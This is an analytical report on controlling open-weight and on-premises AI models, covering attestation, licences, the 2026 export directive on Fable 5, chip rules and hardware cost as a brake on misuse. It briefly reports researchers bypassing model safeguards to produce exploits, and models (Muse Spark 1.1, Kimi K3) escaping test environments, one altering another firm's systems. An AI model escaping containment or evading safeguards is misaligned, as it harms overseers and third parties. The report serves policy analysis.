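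The arrangement relies on confidential computing, in which the processor keeps part of its memory encrypted so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes how this works for AI models:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and specifies which software may use them.
2. The customer's machine starts that software in the protected memory.
3. The hardware produces a signed report of exactly what is running, a step called attestation.
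4. A separate service compares the report with the developer's specification and releases the key only if they match.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

A customer who changes the software doesn't get the key, so the developer can build in a filter that the customer can't remove. With an open-weight model, they could. The customer also can't retrain the model to stop refusing requests, unless the developer offers further training as a feature. But the customer still decides who may use the model and what the logs contain.

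NVIDIA says the protection doesn't cover physical attacks, flaws in the software that runs the model, or attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. It also doesn't cover a dishonest administrator of the service that releases the keys. According to Tse and colleagues, nobody has yet shown that similar methods could control open-weight models at frontier scale.

Google Cloud sells a version of Gemini that runs on the customer's own server but needs a constant internet connection. The customer buys a Dell server with eight H200s in a Google-certified configuration, and a Google technician installs the software. The server then has to keep sending Google proof that it is running the approved software. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the connection is restored.

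Google also offers an air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks. Cirrascale, a cloud company, began selling both in April 2026. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports that the model vanishes when someone cuts the power, which makes sense if the readable weights exist only in working memory.

| Power | With a connection | Without one |
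|---|---|---|
| Identify users | Google knows the organisation, and the organisation knows its users | The same |
| Filter requests | Google can build a filter into the protected software | The same |
| Monitor use | Google can check the software, while the customer keeps the logs | Google depends on the customer's reports |
| Close accounts | Google can presumably stop the model by rejecting the check | Google can end the contract |
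| Update the model | Google can require approved software | The customer has to install updates |
| Withdraw the model | Google can presumably stop it remotely | The customer has to delete its copies |

Without a connection to the customer's hardware, the vendor can still rely on the encryption and any restrictions it built in before delivery. The service that releases the keys presumably has to run on the customer's network too, so the vendor must trust the people who run it. For everything else, the vendor relies on its contract with the customer, and it can refuse future updates and support if the customer breaks the contract.

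Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* leave much of the security to the customer, who has to limit access to a reasonable number of staff, keep access logs, restrict external storage devices, lock the server room and escort visitors. The customer must also report security breaches promptly, install each new release within 30 days and delete all copies when the contract ends. The terms also allow for Google to run the system itself, which would reduce its need to trust the customer. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the product includes tools for detecting harmful content and recording use, but in an isolated network the customer reads the records.

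Similar products may follow. OpenAI and Dell announced in May 2026 that they would bring OpenAI's coding agent to companies' own data centres, according to *Codex On-Premises* (2026). This may not involve delivering the weights, because an agent can work with files on a local machine while the model runs on OpenAI's servers.

Customers may have to accept an older model in return for the vendor's protections and support. Google's documentation for the connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same eight H200s could run the much stronger GLM-5.2. Google is working with Dell to offer the newer Gemini 3 Flash on-premises, according to Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era*.

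The air-gapped terms also forbid using the generative AI services for clinical purposes. A hospital may use Gemini to schedule appointments but not to advise on treatment. If its doctors ask about a diagnosis anyway, Google will probably find out only if the hospital reports it.

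## What licences, laws and export rules can reach

A government or company can enforce a rule about a model only against someone it can identify. That may be the user or a business the user depends on, such as the developer, a host, a cloud company or a chip seller. Users of a closed model depend on its developer for every answer, but someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machine needs a download site and a chip seller only once, and afterwards little more than electricity.

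### What the licences allow

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the model as long as copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. The licence has no list of forbidden uses, so someone who attacks a hospital's computers with GLM-5.2 breaks criminal law but not the licence.

Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models is much stricter, according to IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), a comparison of eight developers' terms. Kimi K3's licence falls between the two.

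| | MIT licence (GLM-5.2) | Kimi K3 licence | Tencent Hunyuan licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None listed | None listed, but users must obey the law | Several, including automated decisions about people's health, credit or jobs |
| Using the model's output to improve other models | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Countries | All | All | Not the EU, the UK or South Korea |
| Extra terms for large businesses | None | A separate agreement for large hosts, and a duty to display the model's name in large products | A separate licence for companies with over 100 million monthly users when the model came out |

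The licence text in Moonshot AI's repository sets two conditions for big businesses. The first applies to companies that offer "Model as a Service", which means giving outsiders access to a model with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million over 12 months. The second requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither condition applies to internal use or to use through Moonshot or its certified partners.

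Under the first condition, a company that hosts any language models for others needs the agreement for all commercial use of K3 that isn't internal. Amazon would need one even to build K3 into a shopping assistant. Some summaries make the condition sound narrower, such as Interconnected's *Kimi’s Tightrope*, which describes it as a limit on reselling K3 as a cloud service. The $20 million threshold also includes revenue unrelated to AI. Interconnected calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

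A hospital or ministry that runs K3 for its own staff can ignore both conditions. If a law firm sends clients letters drafted by K3, the licence doesn't count that use as internal, because outsiders receive the output. The firm still needs no agreement, since it doesn't host models for others. It would need to consider displaying the name only if the service earned more than $20 million a month.

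A developer can't enforce any of these terms until it learns of a breach. Hosts are easy to find because they advertise. Willison noted that OpenRouter already listed seven providers of K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights, and Moonshot could check each of them against its agreements. A private server behind a firewall doesn't appear on these lists. Even if an employee reported a breach, the developer would have to sue, often in another country, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights.

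Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies considering open-weight models, mentions no case in which a developer enforced a use restriction against someone running a model privately. The guide is short and doesn't set out to list cases, so this is weak evidence that such enforcement is rare. Licences probably still influence large organisations, whose lawyers read them before a purchase, though an anonymous person with a graphics card has much less reason to care about them. Cooley's checklist for companies starts with reviewing the licence.

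Organisations that run their own models also take on legal risks that a host might have shared. Moonshot provides K3 "as is" and rejects all liability for its output. Cooley says self-hosting companies may lack the protection that many hosted services offer if an output infringes someone's copyright. They become responsible for securing the system and meeting privacy and breach-notification rules. A hospital that moves to its own server is no longer bound by a developer's usage policy, but it must still follow patient-data laws.

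### How the US government shut off Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a misunderstanding but said the company would comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that both were offline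 by midnight. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and several weaker closed models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but if it is right, the order removed an ability that people could still get from other models.

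Z.ai, a competitor, responded on June 13 by releasing GLM-5.2, advertising it as a model any company could download and run regardless of borders, Lawfare reported. On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, accusing the government of exceeding its legal authority, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and faster warnings about serious ways around its safeguards. On June 26, the government let a limited group of vetted US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

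HSF Kramer describes this as the first time export controls had restricted foreign access to frontier AI models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export something. The legal basis was shaky because the letter cited a rule on military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from everywhere.

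It is also unclear whether answering a prompt is an export. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the weights or code. The department had also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

The government's best reply is probably that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train their own models (distillation). Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, yet the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the US exclude finished programs. The US House seems to have seen a gap in the law too. In January 2026, it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners'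 remote use of controlled US technology. Lawfare argues that the House thought the bill necessary because existing controls hadn't traditionally covered online software.

The directive took effect within hours despite these doubts, because every copy of the models ran on servers belonging to Anthropic or its cloud partners and the government didn't have to find individual users.

### Why the order could not recall published weights

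US export rules don't cover most software and technology that is already public. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, an item falls outside the rules once someone has made it available without restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on a public website. GLM-5.2 clearly qualifies because its licence lets anyone redistribute it. K3 probably does too, since its conditions concern large businesses, not the copying of files. Hunyuan's status is less certain because Tencent's licence excludes some countries.

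The same section still controls two kinds of published files: some encryption software, and files that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a gun. The Commerce Department could try to add model weights as a third, but it would probably face a free-speech challenge, since the Harvard Law Review describes the exemption for published material as an expression of the First Amendment.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was an earlier attempt to control weights, but it deliberately left out public ones. It would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes the rule's exemption for any model already "published" and argues that exemptions like this made the rule largely symbolic. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

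Nobody could have switched off GLM-5.2 the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5, even under a different law. The US government could have ordered Hugging Face, an American company, to delete the files, and ordered American hosts to stop offering the model. But a copy on a server in São Paulo would have kept running, and Z.ai couldn't have stopped it either. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* gives this as the reason open-weight models had so far avoided export restrictions.

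Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The R Street Institute, which opposed the June directive, makes the stricter argument that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can trace chips by their serial numbers, but weights have none, and copying them leaves the original in place.

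Governments might be able to control the weights themselves before a developer publishes them. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to weights, unlike answering their prompts, probably counts as releasing technology. The US government would therefore have a stronger case for stopping an American developer such as Amazon from sharing unpublished weights abroad than it had against Fable 5.

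It has no such power over Moonshot or Z.ai, so for most of the leading open-weight models the decision belongs to the Chinese government. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI and for keeping it secure and controllable. Some observers took the call for openness as a promise that releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. If it stopped releases, buyers could keep the models they already had but might have to rely on American and European developers for new ones.

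### Laws that apply to open-weight models now

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the developer, but partly exempts open-source models. Cooley says developers of open-source models don't have to supply certain technical documents or information for companies that build on the model. They still need a policy for respecting copyright and must publish a summary of their training data.

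Few frontier-scale models are likely to benefit from the exemption, because it doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would reach that limit after about 16 trillion training tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. Moonshot used almost that many tokens for Kimi K2 in 2025, so K3 has probably passed the limit. K3's licence may not count as open source anyway, given its terms for large hosts, and Willison notes that Moonshot doesn't call the model open source.

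Under the EU AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market and fine it for refusing. That would matter a great deal to a company selling an API in Europe but would do little about a copy already running in a Lyon hospital. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, depend on what a system does, regardless of who hosts it.

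Some licences restrict law-abiding European users. In addition to Tencent's territorial limit, Meta's Llama 4 terms don't allow people and companies based in the EU to use its multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. A firm based there can still find the files online but has no permission to run them. IntuitionLabs notes an exception for those who only use a product containing one of the models.

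The United States has no comparable law for general-purpose models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new frontier models before release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models from US companies are exempt. As of August, the White House had no plans to publish the rules. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks the exemption also covers Chinese models, but outsiders can't check this while the rules are secret.

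MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes the exemption and cites Meta as an example. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, broke out of a badly configured security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the reported exemption, version 1.2 would avoid review because its weights would be public, even though it could have the same fault and Meta couldn't withdraw it after release.

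Reviewers could test an open-weight model with its safeguards already removed, to learn what it can do in the worst case while the developer can still decide whether to publish it. This answers the common objection that review is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy's reply, that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through further training or distillation, is weaker because a closed model's developer decides who may train it further and can stop them.

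The US government has also considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, recalled that officials in Washington had debated a ban on open weights a year earlier. The administration signalled that it opposed a ban and, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025), favoured exporting open-weight models instead. By the summer of 2026, some officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned against the idea, and the government didn't adopt a ban.

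MacCarthy also opposes a general ban but would outlaw individual models that fail a safety review. Critics answer that people abroad would simply download them. MacCarthy replies that many users depend on Hugging Face for the files or on Amazon, Google or Microsoft for computers, and that US law can reach all four companies. He is probably right about most users, since most measurable use of open-weight models already takes place on hosting companies' machines. A ban would have much less effect on an organisation that had saved the files and owned a server.

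Public bodies can also refuse to use particular models. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from state-owned devices in early 2025, and the US defence budget law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Such rules are easier to enforce than a general ban because the government owns the machines and can inspect them. Private companies face no such ban. Cooley advises them to check where a foreign model comes from, but not to reject it because of its origin.

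### Chips as a point of control

Accelerators are easier to control than weights because they are physical goods from very few makers. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. The guidance applies the licence requirement for advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate. "D:5" is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China.

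Less advanced accelerators are easier to export. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has decided case by case whether to allow exports of some slower chips to China. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and a laboratory must test each shipment to confirm what the chips can do. Applicants must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, according to the bureau. If a Chinese company wants the chips outside China, the bureau presumes it will refuse the licence (Federal Register, 2026).

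These rules mostly concern where the chips go. A Chinese company could get around them by renting chips in another country. The Singapore-based company Megaspeed provided Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

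A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, addresses this kind of rental. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the main provisions are:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that remotely supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in embargoed countries or Macau.
- Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate who their customers are, including any indirect owners in those countries.
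- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion.
- Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the seller reports the transaction.

Systems that recommend products or social media posts don't count towards the remote-access limit. The bureau says it wants to stop companies in embargoed countries from using American chips to train advanced models. Training takes far more chips than running a finished model, so a Chinese firm that rents eight accelerators to run K3 may well stay below whatever counts as "significant".

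The five-country requirement could affect ordinary buyers more. Suppose a Brazilian university wants one server with eight B300s. The seller now needs a US licence, even if the university has no connection to China. A German university could buy the same server without one, and so could an American company's office in the same Brazilian city. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with pending sales had 90 days to obtain licences. For a small buyer, the delay may matter more than the risk of refusal.

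Chip export rules could affect which open-weight models appear next, though they can't remove models that people already have. If Chinese developers get less computing power for training, their next models may be weaker or come later. That would lengthen the lag behind the frontier for everyone who relies on these models, including American firms that run them locally. The size of the effect depends on how well the rules work and how quickly China's own chip industry grows.

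### What companies that rent out accelerators have to check

Cloud companies know who pays for a machine and how large it is. The November rule relies on this information, but mainly for customers linked to embargoed countries. A French law firm that rents eight accelerators in Paris to run K3 may have to show that it isn't Chinese-owned, but it doesn't have to say which model it plans to run.

The Biden administration proposed wider reporting duties for cloud companies, but they never took effect. The Remote Access Security Act would go further than the November rule. It would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The department could then restrict cloud rentals directly, without relying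 on the licence for the chips. By mid-November, the bill had passed only the House.

A cloud company can ask for a name and proof of ownership, but a customer can hide behind a shell company or split a large job across several providers. Splitting works better for many small jobs than for one copy of K3, because the chips running it need a very fast network between them. A customer who needs 64 linked accelerators therefore has to rent them in one place, where the provider can see the full size of the order. An order for eight is harder to notice because thousands of other customers place similar ones.

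### How small a machine each rule covers

The AI Diffusion Rule shows roughly how large a machine had to be before officials once wanted to be told about it. According to JD Supra, the rule included a duty to notify the government before any shipment with a total processing performance of 3.2 million or more. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. AMD's MI355X does about 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives 40,000 per chip, so a shipment of 80 would have reached the threshold.

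A 64-accelerator system of the kind Moonshot recommends for K3 would have come to about 2.6 million, just under the limit. A single eight-accelerator server would have reached a tenth of the limit. The limit corresponded to about 200 H100s, which were common when the government wrote the rule. As chips get faster, it takes fewer of them to reach a fixed limit.

The table below gives the smallest machine that each current or proposed rule is likely to affect.

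| Rule | Who has to comply | Smallest machine likely to be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 licence | Anyone with a copy | Any machine, but Moonshot is unlikely to find out unless it runs a public service |
| Directive like the one of June 2026 | The developer of a closed model | No machine running downloaded weights |
| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Developers | No machine already running a copy |
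| US voluntary review | Developers of closed models | None |
| Bans on DeepSeek in government | Public bodies | One government laptop |
| Ban on an unsafe open-weight model (only proposed) | Download sites, hosts and cloud companies | One rented accelerator, if the cloud company checked what ran on it |
| Chip export licence | The seller | One eight-accelerator server, in a country where the seller needs a licence |
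| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | Chip exporters and foreign data centres | "Significant" computing power for companies from embargoed countries, probably more than 64 accelerators |
| Remote Access Security Act (passed only by the House) | Companies that give foreigners remote access | Possibly one rented eight-accelerator server |

None of the rules in the table that are already in force would stop an American organisation from buying a 64-accelerator system and running K3 on it for its own staff. Such a system is hard to hide, because its eight servers, with eight B300s each, together draw about 112 kilowatts at full load, and the seller has a record of the buyer's name. But nobody has to tell the government what the machine is for, and neither the seller nor the electricity company can see which model it runs.

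A single server is even harder to detect, because it fits in a small server room and could be used for other work, such as weather forecasting. Export licensing can delay or block its sale in some countries. After delivery, an inspector could confirm that the chips are still there but would have to examine the software to find out whether the owner had installed K3.

Export rules on chips barely affect desktop computers. The US government's 2023 chip rule made allowances for exports intended for consumers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The fastest gaming cards were a partial exception, since Nvidia's RTX 4090 still needed a licence for export to China. In most other countries, a person can buy a comparable card in a shop, download a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and run it the same evening without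 having to explain why.

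## Arguments over hardware cost as a limit on misuse and dependence

Licences and export rules do little to restrict someone who already has the weights and a machine to run them on. The main remaining limit on private use is the price of the machine. It may delay attackers, but it also delays hospitals, universities and small states that want to stop depending on a few companies.

### Does a high price buy time?

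The argument that it does has three premises:

1. At first, only a few rich organisations can produce or run a model with a new ability.
2. The cost of that ability then falls, so poorer attackers get it months or years later.
3. Defenders can use the time in between to prepare.

If all three are true, expensive hardware reduces the harm from a dangerous ability even though it can't keep the ability rare for ever.

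Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model the first two premises with a simple formula:

*Performance = f(g(money spent on training))*

Here g turns dollars into computing operations, and f turns operations into performance. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given sum of money buys more performance (the performance effect). Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe had earlier described the same two effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the richest developers benefit from the same improvements, so they have usually moved past the old frontier by the time a small laboratory reaches it.

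A stronger model's advantage shrinks if a task has a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program would add little. Some harmful tasks may have a ceiling too, because an attacker whose model already succeeds gains little from a stronger one.

The formula covers only training. Once a developer publishes the weights, only the cost of running the model can hold anyone else back.

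Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a frontier model first showing an ability and that ability becoming widespread. It responds to a proposal to keep dangerous models from malicious users indefinitely, comparing this to controlling nuclear weapons if they needed less uranium every year, so that inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear controls have been enormously costly even with a real physical bottleneck.

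### A worked case: six months, then another year

Suppose open-weight models match a new hacking ability after six months, which is close to the lag Barry measured for cyber abilities. Suppose it then takes another year before a model with that ability fits on a desktop machine, a little longer than DeepSeek-R1's level of ability took to get from a server to a gaming card.

| Months since a closed model first had the ability | Who can use it without the developer's permission | What it costs |
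|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Only someone who steals the weights or gets round the developer's safeguards | Hard to estimate |
| 6–18 | Anyone who can pay a host, rent a server or buy one | A few dollars per million tokens, about $1,000 a day, or $786,000 |
| After 18 | Anyone with a high-end desktop machine | Several thousand dollars, once |

The first six months of delay come from the closed developer's lead, not from the price of a server. That price adds a further year only for people who can't or won't use someone else's machine. During that year, other attackers have to go through a host or cloud company that might notice them, but after month 18 they no longer need to.

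Whether six months is enough depends on what defenders have to fix. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, but a hospital may need years to replace old equipment. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the open release or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. With a six-month buffer, a reliable warning three months before the ability first appeared would give defenders nine months, without restricting anyone's access.

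Selected defenders had Claude Mythos Preview for about five months before GLM-5.3 gave everyone comparable abilities, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That figure includes all the vulnerabilities they found, whether or not they were fixed, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restricted release worked. It is still good evidence that defenders can get a lot done in a few months.

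Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the delay mattered so much. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence of new harm and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, Lambert concedes that "fine" may understate the turbulence, but largely stands by the argument and still expects expensive repairs rather than a disaster.

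The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release could mean that defenders' five-month head start with Mythos worked, or that the danger was exaggerated. A better test would compare software that the selected defenders had examined with similar software they hadn't. If attackers using open-weight models succeed far more often against the unexamined software, the delay prevented harm.

The third premise is weakest where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give biotechnology as a possible example, because even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

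### Renting by the hour

The case against relying on cost is short:

1. Anyone can rent accelerators by the hour or pay a host per token.
2. A harmful task may need only a few days of computing.
3. People planning serious harm can often find a few thousand dollars.

The price of a server may stop few determined attackers. In experiments for Epoch AI, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing per version. The researchers used APIs, so they didn't need their own hardware, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

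But the $1,000 leaves out preparation. The Firefox research cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment, and around $100,000 spent on Google Chrome produced no successful attack. Preparation and skill were therefore a bigger obstacle than computing. They may not remain an obstacle, because an attacker can reuse a working setup or copy someone else's.

Hardware prices burden legitimate users much more than people who misuse models. A hospital that wants to keep patient records in-house needs a machine every day for years, at roughly $300,000 a year for Kimi K3. By contrast, Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours per attempt. Renting eight B200s for that long costs about $2,000, and they should be enough to run GLM-5.3 if it needs about the same hardware as GLM-5.2.

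Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives a reason to think cost could become a stronger barrier. Models increasingly get better answers by doing more computing on each question. Ord cites an estimate that multiplying the computing per answer by 10 can help as much as multiplying the computing used in training by 3 to 10. But with 100 times as much computing per task, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. If the best abilities depend on this extra computing, downloading the weights gives a user only part of what a model can do. Open-weight models would then matter somewhat less, for good and for harm, and people with more money would get better AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord contrasted this with Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as everyone else.

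The argument is stronger for large volumes of tasks than for single tasks. Suppose a task normally takes 10,000 output tokens and the attacker pays $4.40 per million, the API price Peng and colleagues list for GLM-5.2.

| Computing per task | Cost of one task | Cost of 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $0.04 | $440 |
| 100 times as much | $4.40 | $44,000 |
| 1,000 times as much | $44 | $440,000 |
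| 100,000 times as much | $4,400 | $44 million |

A criminal who wants to send a carefully researched fraud to 10,000 people has to pay the amounts in the right-hand column, but one with a single target pays only those in the middle column, the largest of which is less than the price of a used car. Ord accepts that misuse could become easier when it needs high performance on only a few tasks, because more models could reach the necessary level. An older open-weight model might then become dangerous without any new release, and the timetable in the worked case would no longer hold.

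With current methods, extra computing often stops helping beyond some point. According to Ord, it helps most when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. The same is probably true of hacking, since an attack on a test machine either works or fails. Success at persuading someone or planning an operation is harder to check.

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once capable models run on local hardware, the chance to detect people using them for weapons "has gone out the window". This is already true of models that fit on a desktop, but it is an overstatement for frontier-scale models in 2026, because someone without several hundred thousand dollars still needs to use a company's machine to run one.

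### Independence from providers

Hardware costs look different to a public institution that is worried about its suppliers. The argument for running models locally is:

1. A provider, or the government it answers to, can cut off a customer, read the customer's prompts or raise the price.
2. An institution with its own copy of the weights and its own machine avoids all three.
3. For a hospital, court or ministry, losing access or confidentiality could do serious damage.

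Such institutions therefore have reason to run their own models even if it costs more, and governments have reason to help them. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists cost, privacy and control as the main reasons for adopting open-weight models, but adds that many organisations aren't dealing with the models' risks.

Protection against being cut off is a strong reason to buy a machine. In June 2026, a US directive cut off customers everywhere from two of Anthropic's models within hours. Privacy is also a good reason, as the confidentiality agreements at Mattheij's firm show. Protection against overcharging is a weaker one, since few institutions have enough work to make owning a machine cheaper. Competition between hosts of open-weight models already keeps prices down for customers who buy no hardware.

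Critics can reply that local running only changes whom an institution depends on. It has to buy chips from Nvidia or one of very few competitors, often under US export rules, and it needs Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba or another developer to keep publishing weights. The two kinds of dependence differ mainly in how quickly they hurt:

| Event | Customer of a closed model's API | Institution with its own server and weights |
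|---|---|---|
| Provider or government ends access | Loses the model the same day | Keeps working |
| Provider raises its price | Pays more or has to switch | Keeps working |
| Chip exports to the country stop | May notice nothing if the provider is abroad | Keeps working, but can't easily expand or replace the server |
| Developers stop publishing weights | Notices nothing | Keeps its model, which falls further behind the frontier |

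An owner would usually have months or years to respond, while an API customer might have hours. This is an advantage of ownership, but owners are also exposed to the events in the last two rows, which an API customer can ignore.

An institution that mainly fears being cut off by its AI provider could protect itself for much less than the price of an on-premises machine. It could store the weights of a good open-weight model, arrange to run it with a cloud company in its own country, and test the setup once or twice a year. If it lost its usual provider, it could be working again within days. This wouldn't protect its data as well as an on-premises machine, and it would fail if everyone else in the country wanted the same accelerators at the same time.

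### Releasing models in tiers

If hardware cost gives only limited protection, governments and developers need other ways to reduce misuse while still letting people run models locally. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes testing each model's risks to decide how openly to release it. Because publishing can't be undone, the developer should have good evidence of safety first. Most models could remain open. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the same researchers, suggests that for high-stakes fields, some weights might go only to verified users with an approved purpose.

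They use OpenAI's GPT-OSS to show why developers need a common standard. Before publishing it in 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it wasn't "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's standard can also weaken over time, because if every new model only has to be about as safe as those already available, each release makes the next slightly more dangerous one easier to justify.

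A developer outside the tier system can undermine it by publishing an equally capable model, and a single leaked copy is enough to end verified access. Even if the system only delayed publication by some months, it would still give society more time to adapt.

Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3 shows that a developer may delay a release voluntarily. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. The delay probably did little to make the model safer. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. A useful tier system would have to make release depend on the results of such tests, not just on elapsed time.

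### The same review for open and closed models

MacCarthy wants governments to review both open and closed models, because publishing the weights is a business decision that doesn't make a model's ordinary use any safer. The best reason for such reviews is the risk of accidents. According to cybersecurity researchers, Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, as some closed models have done. An attacker can remove a model's safeguards, but a university running K3 for its students has good reason to keep them. A review that made the model behave better would therefore protect honest users even if it didn't stop criminals.

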